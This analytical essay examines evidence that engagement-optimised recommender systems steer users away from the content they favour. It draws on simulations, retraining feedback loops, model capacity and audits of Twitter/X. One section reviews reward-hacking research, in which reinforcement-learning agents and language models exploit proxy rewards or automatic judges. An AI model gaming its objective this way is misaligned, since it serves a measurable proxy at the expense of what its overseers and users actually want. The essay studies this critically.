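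Their second experiment, with 753 white men, is stronger evidence for magnification than for the effect of speed. Participants favoured their own group by 0.8 points with plenty of time and by 0.5 points in a hurry, and neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithms still ranked own-group films 1.9 and 3.3 places higher, respectively. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices. But an algorithm would magnify a chance difference in the same way, because all its rankings come from one set of training data.

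On Facebook, Agan and colleagues compared News Feed with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. The 300 people they surveyed reported choosing friends more deliberately than posts on all nine measures. The researchers found a bias against out-groups in News Feed but no detectable bias in the friend suggestions, both in the United States, where they defined groups by race, and in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. They acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The question is still open, and *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), an entry in a registry of randomised trials, describes an online experiment to test the same idea.

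If they are right, a model trained on behaviour such as pausing over a video would promote more unfavoured content than one trained on purchases or friend requests. Their experiments did not measure favourites, so this is still a prediction. Zhu and colleagues' simulations can't test it either, because their simulated users have no separate fast and slow ways of choosing.

### Retraining on the system's own output

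Zhu and colleagues trained each of their models on logs from the oracles, whereas a deployed recommender usually retrains on its own logs. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes the resulting cycle in a summary of work by Agan and colleagues, in which people who act automatically on a ranked list reinforce the algorithm's choices.

The transport example shows how quickly this can happen. At a mix ratio of 0.45, the pointwise model predicts a click rate of 0.280 for the train and 0.276 for the coach, so it puts the train first everywhere. In the orders for which Zhu and colleagues published click probabilities, the click rates in the next log would then be about 0.37 for the train and 0.20 for the coach. At a mix ratio of 0.5, the coach is narrowly ahead, and if the two coaches go on top, the next click rates would be about 0.37 for the coach and 0.18 for the train.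 After one round of retraining, a tiny difference in the original data has become a lead of about two to one, although travellers' tastes have not changed. The item in first place gets more clicks because it is first, and a model retrained on those clicks predicts a higher click rate for it.

Tastes do change in the model of Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. The recommender describes the user and each item with a list of numbers and combines them into a score $s$, which is positive if it predicts that the user will probably like the item. After each response, it adjusts its description of the user. The user's actual probability of liking an item is

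$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,a\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\sigma(s)$ is the recommender's prediction, and $\gamma$ sets how easily the user is influenced. The constant $K$ is about 2.33, and $a$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.5 and an item's score is 0.5, the recommender predicts a 0.62 probability that the user likes the item, but the actual probability is 0.79. For a score of −0.5, the prediction is 0.38 and the actual probability is 0.21. The recommender then moves its scores further from zero to match, the user's tastes become more extreme, and the process repeats. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never settles as long as the items are varied enough and the recommender doesn't start with a completely blank description of the user. In their simulations, the probability that the user likes an item drifts towards 1 for items with positive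 scores and towards 0 for the rest.

The proof depends heavily on its definition of the user. In the formula, the user's taste is always the recommender's prediction plus a push in the same direction, so the user has no taste of their own that could contradict the recommender. If the recommender mistakenly gave a folk listener a positive score for dance music, the listener would like dance music. This model of the user is useful for showing what happens when people reinforce a recommender's guesses, but it can't distinguish learning what someone likes from changing it.

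This predicts nearly the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found for unfavoured content. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a summary by the same researchers, states that items a user did not initially favour become less likely to appear. Recommendations would then concentrate on favourites, and FCTR would stay high or rise.

One of Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations seems to be an exception. They made between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the items "problematic" and found that the recommender showed more and more of them over time, however rare they were. It reached them through ordinary items that appealed to the user. But Kalimeris and colleagues had designed these users to be drawn to the problematic items from the start, so under Zhu and colleagues' measure, those items would be favourites that the recommender had not yet shown much.

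A live experiment at Facebook suggests that such a loop can show users more of one kind of content than is good even for the platform. Kalimeris and colleagues selected users for whom borderline nudity had made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. They cut the recommender's scores for such videos to a tenth for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw less of this content and interacted with videos up to 2 per cent more than the control group. The experiment didn't measure whether earlier recommendations had changed anyone's tastes.

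*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of recommendations with monthly retraining but did not model changes in users' tastes. It ran eight recommenders, including DeepFM, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. An "adoption rate" set how often users picked from the recommender's 20 suggestions instead of choosing for themselves. At the end, users with a higher adoption rate had often spread their consumption more evenly across items, especially on Last.fm. But at any fixed adoption rate, each user's consumption became more concentrated month by month.

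Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop. However, they report it for every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where users ignore the recommender entirely. At least some of the narrowing must therefore come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. Forty per cent of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, and another 40 per cent are popular with everyone.

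Their results for the whole population are better evidence of the recommender's influence, because they change with the adoption rate. On the Amazon data, going from no adoption to full adoption of a recommender called SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient of purchases from 0.71 to 0.95. The coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. A simpler method, ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already bought, also sent some buyers to niche products. On Last.fm, the changes were smaller, and the top items gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them.

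These simulated users have no fixed ranking of items by personal taste, so the study can't count clicks on unfavoured content. Its results do suggest that a retrained system that behaves like SpectralCF on Amazon would recommend popular products to everyone, so shoppers with unusual tastes would get more items they don't favour. On a music service like Last.fm, the same retraining loop would mostly recommend what people already listen to.

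## Whether a more expressive model steers more

Zhu and colleagues find that training on steered logs pushes every model they tested towards steering, some more than others. They conclude that models with "more powerful modeling abilities" are more sensitive to changes in how manipulative their training data is. This is a narrower claim than saying that better models steer more, although they sometimes blur the two, for instance when they write that advanced rerankers "over-exploit" the influence of items on one another.

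The difference matters because a sensitive model also responds more to clean data. Suppose model A's FCTR falls from 0.80 to 0.60 as the mix ratio rises from 0 to 1, while model B's falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Model A is twice as sensitive. It steers more than B when the click-seeking oracle supplied over half of the data, and less when the oracle supplied under half. A similar crossover occurred in the game simulation between models that track recent clicks and models that don't.

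Zhu and colleagues also use "modelling ability" in an unusual sense, to mean the complexity of the user and item information that a model takes into account. They state that they don't mean the complexity of the neural network. SetRank has more modelling ability than DeepFM because it takes the whole slate as input. By this definition, a pointwise network with a billion parameters would have less modelling ability than a tiny reranker.

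The mix ratio is constant within each of their results tables, so the tables allow a comparison of models trained on the same data but not a test of the sensitivity claim. The evidence for that claim comes from the curves over different ratios.

### Inputs, architecture and loss

Zhu and colleagues say recommenders have developed in three ways, through more complex networks, richer interaction data and more active optimisation goals. Their experiments often change two or three of these at once. The table lists the main comparisons and the change in each metric from the first model to the second.

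| Comparison | What differs | Change in CTR | Change in FCTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFM to LambdaFM (search logs) | Loss | +0.000 | −0.028 |
| DeepFM to SetRank (search logs) | Inputs, architecture and loss | +0.002 | −0.017 |
| DNN to GRU (topics) | Inputs and architecture | +0.010 | −0.209 |
| GRU, static to dynamic (games) | Inputs | +0.021 | −0.059 |
| DIN, static to dynamic (games) | Inputs | +0.028 | −0.018 |
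| BERT4Rec, static to dynamic (games) | Inputs | +0.037 | −0.084 |
| GRU to DIN, both static (games) | Architecture | −0.011 | −0.005 |
| GRU to DIN, both dynamic (games) | Architecture | −0.004 | +0.037 |

The first two rows make it hard to credit SetRank's steering to its use of the whole slate as input. LambdaFM is DeepFM with a different loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Changing the loss lowers FCTR more than switching to SetRank does, even though the switch changes the loss, the inputs and the architecture. LambdaFM also has the highest manipulation score of the three, which can't be due to greater modelling ability because it has no more than DeepFM. Isolating the effect of using the whole slate would require training SetRank and DeepFM with the same loss, and preferably also training a version of SetRank without the neighbouring items as input.

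The game simulation provides the best evidence on the effect of inputs. The static and dynamic versions of each model differ only in their input, so network size can't explain why FCTR falls in all three pairs.

Architecture matters little in the static versions, whose FCTRs range from 0.6917 to 0.6967. In the versions that use recent clicks, FCTRs range from 0.6106 to 0.6738, a spread about 13 times as wide. Architecture seems to start to matter when the network has informative input. Comparing GRU with DIN isolates the effect of architecture better, because BERT4Rec is also trained differently.

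The results tables have no error bars, so it's hard to tell which of these differences would remain after retraining. The static models agree closely, which suggests that chance variation is small, at least for them. Dynamic models could vary more, because each click affects the next slate, and a small difference between two trained networks can grow over a session. If recent clicks made no difference on average, FCTR would still fall in all three pairs about one time in eight. The sizes of the falls make chance a less likely explanation, but repeated training runs would settle the question with little compute.

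### What extra parameters could change

Capacity ordinarily means the size of the network, usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Zhu and colleagues don't report parameter counts or deliberately vary network size.

In theory, a model that predicts clicks can do no better than predict the average click rate in the log for each combination of its inputs. With enough data, a larger network can get closer to these averages, but once it matches them, more parameters make no difference. Extra size therefore increases steering only if the best predictions lead users further from their favourites than the smaller network's approximations did.

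The transport example can go either way. Imagine a reranker that is too small to learn how the options affect one another and so behaves like a pointwise model. A larger one learns that the coach gets more clicks when the bad coach is present. With the click rates derived earlier for each mix ratio, the two rerankers would do the following:

- At a mix ratio of 0.45, the small reranker puts the train, the user's favourite, above the coach on every slate. The large one puts the coach above the train whenever the bad coach is present, so it steers more.
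- At a mix ratio of 1, the small reranker puts the coach above the train on every slate. The large one does so only when the bad coach is present, so it steers less.

In Zhu and colleagues' transport experiment, SetRank had a lower FCTR than DeepFM at a ratio of 1, which is the opposite of the second case. So the example must leave out something important, perhaps the variation among the 100 groups of options. It still shows that a larger network doesn't have to steer more, even when the data is full of steering.

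### Larger agents and faulty rewards

Direct evidence on size comes from outside recommendation. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the size of reinforcement learning agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. One of their motivating examples is a recommender whose designers care about users' well-being but optimise clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure. They call the measurable stand-in the proxy reward and the intended goal the true reward. An agent is "reward hacking" when it raises the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

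"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" used four simulated tasks: controlling road traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. It defined nine faulty proxy rewards across these tasks. It then varied the width and depth of the agents' networks, which changed the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

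In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The true goal includes a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the stopped cars made no progress.

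The true reward fell as model size increased for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour above a certain size. Pan and colleagues point out that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted these changes.

The type of proxy also seems to matter. In four cases, the proxy contained the right goals but weighted them wrongly, and the true reward fell in only one of these. In another four, the proxy used a different quantity for the same idea, such as speed instead of short journeys, and the true reward fell in three. In the ninth case, the proxy covered too small an area, and the true reward also fell. Using clicks to measure what people favour resembles the speed example, which makes the result more worrying for recommenders, though there are very few cases.

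Larger agents did better in one of the Riverraid tasks. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, which helped with both rewards because planes that survived longer also passed more checkpoints and earned more points. Similarly, a larger recommender that learned a listener's taste for obscure folk music could gain clicks and serve the listener better.

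Pan and colleagues also tested something closer to Zhu and colleagues' idea of modelling ability. In the COVID task, they gave the agent better information by increasing the rate of random testing in the population. The proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell slightly, so better information can also make outcomes worse.

This is hard to apply to recommenders, mainly because these agents trained on the proxy reward and could try actions to see what raised it. DeepFM, SetRank and the sequential models learn to predict clicks in a fixed log, so a larger version gets no reward for discovering a new way to attract clicks. A larger version of the PPO oracle, whose reward was clicks, would be a better match for those agents.

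### Later results from language models

Researchers have since studied the same problem in language models, usually by training a model to score well with an automatic judge and then checking its answers with a more reliable one. The results don't support a simple rule about size.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from training against the judge, but the gap between the judge's score and the more reliable score was almost the same for both. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reference panel rated larger models higher, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a rate comparable to that of smaller models. So larger models answered better without becoming noticeably more or less prone to exploiting the judge.

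Other experiments do find a difference, but not always in the same direction. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, though the lowest rate, from a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, was still 11.9 per cent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size and was more common at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

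The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained models of four sizes against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality but peaked at around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion model peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. With a judge that gave only its answer, larger models did better across all the sizes tested. The paper cautions that the early decline doesn't prove extra capacity is harmful in itself. Comparing models late in training could therefore make larger ones look worse than comparing each at its peak would.

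*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Small recommenders similarly rely too much on popularity, which is also a simple feature.

### When a small recommender can't represent someone's taste

Many recommenders are dot-product models. They describe each user and each item with a list of $d$ numbers, then multiply the matching entries and add up the results to get a score. The number $d$ is the model's dimension. If $d$ is 1, the score is the user's number multiplied by the item's. All users with a positive number then get the items in the same order, and those with a negative number get the reverse, so the model can't serve a listener whose tastes fit neither order. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023)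 describes these two orders as the popularity ranking and its reverse.

A model with a higher dimension can rank items in more orders. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that a model with dimension $d$ and $n$ items can produce at most $n^{\min(K,\,2d)}$ different top-$K$ lists. This limit grows exponentially with $d$ until $2d$ reaches $K$.

They also trained a widely used dot-product method at different dimensions on records of films, songs and product reviews. The low-dimensional versions recommended far more popular items. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. An engineer who looked only at accuracy might choose the smaller model because it is cheaper to run, without noticing the difference in coverage.

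More dimensions did not always reduce the reliance on popular items. On the film data, Ohsaka and Togashi tested up to 4,096 dimensions. Popularity bias was lowest at 512, but ranking quality was better at higher dimensions. On the song data, the version with the best ranking quality also had the least popularity bias.

Retraining put small models at a greater disadvantage. Ohsaka and Togashi trained each model on half of each user's record and had it recommend 50 items to each user. They then added the recommended items that appeared in the hidden half to the training data and trained the model again. On the song data, the 64-dimensional model's recommendations yielded data on only a small proportion of the songs, and the gap between it and the larger models grew over the next few rounds. On the film data, the larger models did slightly worse in the first round and better afterwards, so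 anyone relying on a single offline test would have picked the wrong model.

Small models of this kind can lead people to unfavoured content without psychological tricks. Someone with unusual tastes gets popular items because the model can't represent what they like. That person's FCTR would be low, but the platform wouldn't gain clicks compared with an unbiased ranking. Zhu and colleagues wouldn't call this effective manipulation, although the manipulation score would still rise.

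*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) compared eight personalised methods over repeated rounds of recommendation and retraining. In each round, every simulated user picked one item from a list of 30 and rated it. Two neural models, NeuMF and Mult-VAE, recommended more of the catalogue than most of the simpler methods and gave more exposure to rarely chosen items. They kept this advantage over time but were often no more accurate. Some of the most accurate methods, including two simple linear ones, concentrated on fewer items as the rounds went on.

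This suggests that a complex model can have lasting advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. However, UserKNN, a simple method that looks for users with similar histories, covered about as much of the catalogue as the neural models. The neural models' advantage may also come more from their dimension than from their complexity. Ohsaka and Togashi show that models like Mult-VAE can be treated as dot-product models, and they cite earlier work in which such models had 600 dimensions and the simpler baseline had 200.

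Holzleitner and colleagues' experiment can't measure steering because its users have no favourites. They choose from the list at random, with an equal chance for every item, and then usually rate their choice highly. A model that covers more of the catalogue therefore doesn't necessarily give anyone more of what they like.

### A simple model that changes tastes

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, gave their simulated users changing preferences, and their results are a warning against blaming model complexity. They tested eleven recommenders, from simple baselines to neural networks, ten times each, and reported 95 per cent confidence intervals. In one environment, each recommendation makes the user like its topic a little more and the other topics a little less, but users get bored if they see the same topic too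 often.

The simplest recommender after random choice was TopPop, which recommends to everyone the items with the highest average ratings. The average preference for each topic started at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and by the end of the run with TopPop it was above 4.5 for two topics. The ratings of the items TopPop recommended also rose considerably during the run.

Krauth and colleagues also ran the experiment with the same users and initial data but fixed the users' preferences. TopPop then did no better than random recommendations, so its advantage in the first experiment came from changing what people liked. Under Zhu and colleagues' revised definition, this would count as manipulation if the higher ratings brought the platform more revenue. But TopPop has no information about the individual user, and the initial data came from randomly chosen user-item pairs, not from an earlier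 recommender that steered people.

The result shows that a recommender can change tastes without being expressive, simply by showing everyone the same few things. But the rule that exposure increases liking was part of the simulation, so the result doesn't show that popularity lists have this effect on real people. It also doesn't establish that the more complex recommenders changed preferences less.

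### An experiment on size alone

The distinction between the two kinds of capacity matters more for large recommenders such as OneRec. A system that generates whole lists has more modelling ability, in Zhu and colleagues' sense, than a pointwise model. If its network is also much larger, comparing it with the system it replaced can't show which change affected users. The live results for OneRec and Gryphon-v2 can't show this either, because they measure engagement.

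A researcher could use Mirror to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of the information it receives. They could train SetRank at, say, five sizes, from ten thousand to a hundred million parameters, with the same loss and the same logs from the search simulation. Each size would have two versions, one that reads the whole slate and one with the neighbouring items blanked out. Comparing the two versions at one size would isolate the effect of including the neighbouring items, and comparing sizes within one version would isolate the effect of size.

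Each model would need training at several mix ratios, because the claim is about sensitivity. If $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ the mix ratio, a simple summary of the results would be

$$FCTR = b_0 + b_1\log_{10}N + b_2\,\alpha + b_3\,\alpha\log_{10}N$$

A network ten times as large would then change FCTR by $b_1 + b_3\alpha$. If $b_1$ were 0.01 and $b_3$ were −0.03, the larger network would raise FCTR by 0.01 on clean data and lower it by 0.02 on data from the click-seeking oracle alone. If Zhu and colleagues' claim extends to size, $b_3$ should be negative. If the only effect of size is to model users better, FCTR should rise with size at every mix ratio. The formula assumes smooth changes, so the researcher should also plot each ratio separately. The sudden transitions that Pan and colleagues found are a good reason to test more than two sizes.

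Training each model several times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of its training data, would provide the missing error bars. Ten seeds per model would usually be enough to detect a difference in FCTR as small as the one between DeepFM and SetRank, if the standard deviation between seeds were below about 0.014. Testing every combination of five sizes, two versions, five mix ratios and ten seeds would take 500 training runs.

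Other details could easily spoil the comparison. The best learning rate often depends on a network's size, so using one rate for every network would put some sizes at a disadvantage. The researcher should also measure CTR and FCTR throughout training, since large and small models may peak at different times. A large network might memorise the clicks in its training data, so the experiment should include new users as well. The experiment would also need more than the original ten pages per user, or the larger networks might mostly be fitting noise.

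Even a well-run version would have a limitation that is hard to avoid, because the simulated searcher is itself a neural network. Once a recommender has learned to predict the searcher's clicks perfectly, extra parameters can't improve its predictions. If steering stopped changing above a certain model size, that could be because the simulated searcher is too simple. With real people, a larger network might learn more about both their tastes and their weaknesses.

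## What is known about real users

Zhu and colleagues conclude from both of their data-driven experiments that "real users" can be manipulated, but the searchers and game players were simulated by neural networks fitted to logs. The conclusion applies to people only if these networks respond to lists from a recommender optimised for clicks as people would.

### How a simulated user can be wrong

AICM, the simulated searcher, was trained on logs from a commercial search engine, which mostly put its better results at the top. A click-seeking oracle produces pages that such an engine rarely would, such as one with the user's favourite in fourth place behind three mediocre results. AICM's click probabilities are less reliable for these pages because its training data contained few like them.

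The same problem affects the favourites. AICM's estimate for a result doesn't depend on anything further down the page, so a page with one result is equivalent to the top of a longer page. The initial preference score is therefore AICM's estimate of how often the user would click a result if it were ranked first. That estimate is an extrapolation for a result that the search engine always ranked ninth.

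The click-seeking oracle tends to pick orders whose clicks AICM overestimates, which could inflate its results a good deal. Suppose a user would click equally often on all 120 orders of a five-item page, and AICM's estimates for the orders are off by random, independent amounts with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The highest of the 120 estimates will then be about 13 per cent too high on average. Because AICM also generates the clicks, the simulation counts this 13 per cent as a real gain. Errors with a standard deviation of about 7 per cent would produce the whole 18 per cent by which this oracle beat the unbiased one. Real errors aren't independent, because orders with the same result on top share much of their error. The illusory part of the gain is therefore probably smaller, but the published results don't show how large it is.

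The game experiment is more exposed to this problem. The PPO oracle trained directly on the simulated players and could choose from far more lists. It got 26 per cent more clicks than the unbiased oracle, and some of the extra clicks may come from lists on which the network is wrong.

On a live platform, a disappointing list would get few clicks, and training on the next log would correct the mistake. In the simulation, the same network generates the clicks at every stage, so recommenders trained on the oracle's logs can learn the network's errors and gain clicks from them in the final test.

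One inexpensive check would be to fit two user models to separate halves of the real logs, let the oracle search for the best order with one and count the clicks with the other. Any gain that vanished would have been error. (Mistakes that both models share would survive.)

### What the tests on shuffled pages show

Zhu and colleagues justify their choice of AICM by citing experiments in which it handled different rankings better than other neural click models. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2021), three of whom also co-wrote Zhu and colleagues' paper, report these experiments in *An Adversarial Imitation Click Model for Information Retrieval*. They shuffled the ten results on each page, or shuffled the top five and the bottom five separately, and had each click model generate clicks for the new pages.

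Nobody had ever clicked on the shuffled pages, so the generated clicks could not be compared directly with human ones. A second click model was used to compare them indirectly. In one test, it learned from the generated clicks and predicted real ones. In the other, it learned from real clicks and predicted the generated ones. AICM gave the best and most stable results, with or without shuffling.

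However, all the real clicks in these tests come from pages in their original order. If people behave differently on badly ordered pages, a model that captured this could score worse than one that didn't. The tests are good evidence that AICM doesn't break down on unusual pages, but weak evidence that it responds to them as people do, which is what a study of steering needs.

AICM's errors could also hide steering. Even on unshuffled pages, its clicks were slightly easier to predict than real ones. Perplexity, a measure on which 1 means perfect prediction and 2 is no better than a coin toss, was 1.138 for AICM's clicks and 1.141 for people's. Dai and colleagues suggest that AICM has learned a simpler pattern and dropped the outliers. Those outliers may include any people who react unusually strongly to the order of a page.

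Zhu and colleagues offer no comparable evidence for the simulated game players. They check that the network takes the right inputs and gives the right outputs, and they treat how researchers obtain user models as outside the paper's scope.

Yao and colleagues deliberately used lazy and random users instead of realistic ones. They argue that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender. Simple test users can still reveal a bad experience that a recommender might give a few people, but not how common that experience is.

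### How much depends on the assumed chooser

In the kettle shop's order C E A B D, the favourites, A and B, come third and fourth. This order completely steers a customer who always buys the first kettle on the list, since that customer never gets a favourite, but it does not steer one who reads the whole list and always buys A.

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, compared 14 such assumptions with what people did, using the ratings of 2,461 people on the film site MovieLens from 2008 to 2010. They trained five recommenders on the first year and simulated the other two years in periods of 30 days. In each period, each recommender suggested ten films, a simulated chooser picked some of them, and the recommender retrained on the picks. One chooser took the top two films, another took two at random, and several others favoured films near the top to different degrees.

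None of them predicted people's actual choices well. The best combination of recommender and chooser picked a film that the user actually rated highly in that period only 4.2 per cent of the time. The genres in the simulated and real histories matched much more closely. With a recommender called ItemKNN, the match ranged from 0.842 to 0.871, where 1 is a perfect match. But even the chooser with the best average match matched best of the 14 for only 25.8 per cent of users.

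The two measures also rank the choosers differently. With another recommender, EASEr, the chooser with the most exact matches had the worst average match on genres, probably because of how many films it picks. If it decides on each film separately, it takes about 3.4 of the ten films per period, which gives it more chances of an exact match but also changes the simulated history more. One of the best choosers on genres takes less than half a film per period, while real users averaged about two. Its history stays close to the real one it started from, so a chooser can match well on genres without being realistic.

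Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user the chooser that had suited that user best with ItemKNN. With EASEr, this raised the average genre match only from 0.873 to 0.875, even though the researchers had selected the choosers using the same two years of real behaviour.

The study varied the recommender and the chooser and measured how well simulations fit logged behaviour. It did not measure clicks that went against users' prior preferences, changes in those preferences or regret, so it doesn't establish that Zhu and colleagues' findings would reverse with a different chooser. It is a good reason to repeat their experiments with several choosers.

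### Recommended but not consumed

Whether people follow recommendations also matters when researchers study live platforms. Some researchers ran automated accounts on YouTube and found that following its recommendations led to increasingly extreme videos. Others examined people's browsing records and found that recommendations were not the main route to such videos, which people often reached from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) reproduces both findings in a simulation.

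It has 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender suggests 20 items that similar users have consumed, and the user picks one.

In the first simulation, users pick at random, much as an automated account would. If they start with one far-right item in their history, the share of far-right recommendations rises from about 13 per cent, roughly the topic's share of the catalogue, to about 17 per cent after 20 steps. In the second simulation, users pick each item with a probability proportional to its value to them. These users consume no more of the extreme topics than they would if they picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender, and on average they consume less.

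A recommender can therefore favour items that few people want without getting people to consume more of them, so counting what it offers is poor evidence of steering. This is a particular problem for Zhu and colleagues' topic experiment, where FCTR seems to measure how often the recommender offered a favourite.

But having a choice protects users in the second simulation. If the recommender offered one item at a time and the user had to take it, the two simulations would give the same result. A page of thumbnails is closer to the second simulation, while a queue that plays automatically is closer to the first, at least for people who rarely skip.

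Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that both findings can be true at once under one reasonable set of parameters, but not that this happens on YouTube. The model holds users' tastes fixed, so it can be used to study consumption against prior preferences but not changed preferences or regret. The two simulations use the same recommender, trained on the same data, but differ in how users choose.

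### What Twitter users wanted to see

The most direct evidence about a live feed comes from a February 2023 audit of Twitter, now X, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, hiding them in the process. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read tweets from both feeds in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

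| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

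The last two rows are the most relevant here. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 45 per cent of the time. Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. The results for political tweets, but not for tweets as a whole, resemble the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, where clicks rise while users see less of the content they favour.

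Milli and colleagues also built a feed that, unlike the chronological one, ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten rated highest. This feed was bound to do better on the ratings, but it also had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. Most of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

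Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed more one-sided, at least in politics. Agan and colleagues' audit of Facebook had suggested the opposite for race and religion, because the feed ranked posts by people of another race or religion lower than users' own ratings justified. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking hostile tweets below equally rated tweets that were not hostile. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

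The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent) and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent). Rating tweets one at a time also differs from scrolling past them. The algorithm influenced the chronological feed too, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

The audit has no record of what participants wanted before they joined Twitter. They answered its question after reading each tweet, so their answers come closer to measuring regret, but they weren't asked whether they regretted the time they spent. Readers' feelings about the other side are immediate reactions and may not last. The audit compared one working algorithm with a chronological list, so it can't separate the effects of the model, its training data and the goals Twitter set for it.

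Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that tweets without any likes appeared 88 per cent less than they would have without the algorithm. Among tweets with likes, those with a middling rate of likes got the biggest boost, rather than those with the highest. The audit compared exposure with engagement and didn't measure what people wanted.

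### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied X in September and October 2024. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model then labelled the values in posts from the accounts these people followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

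People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between a person's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, where 1 means an identical ranking. The correlation between people's own values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037).

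Participants thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did. This is one of the few measurements that bear on covertness.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain part of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. With that weight, a post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.37, while one with a 25 per cent chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.25. A user who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it, even if the model predicts every response correctly.

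If this is right, the feed's objective can cause a mismatch that a better model wouldn't remove. But the evidence about replies is limited. The researchers had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8 per cent of engagements were replies, so there may have been about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

The study is also less relevant to Zhu and colleagues' question than the Twitter audit is. Someone who cares a lot about tradition may still want to read about football, so a mismatch in values doesn't mean the feed shows people posts they don't want. The study compared what users engaged with to the values they stated, but didn't measure whether the feed changed those values or whether users regretted anything. It also didn't vary the model or the training data.

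### Experiments on live feeds

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to assign different feeds at random and follow users over time. Rystrøm's study of Amazon ratings covers two decades but does not compare randomly assigned feeds. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on how much people disliked the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

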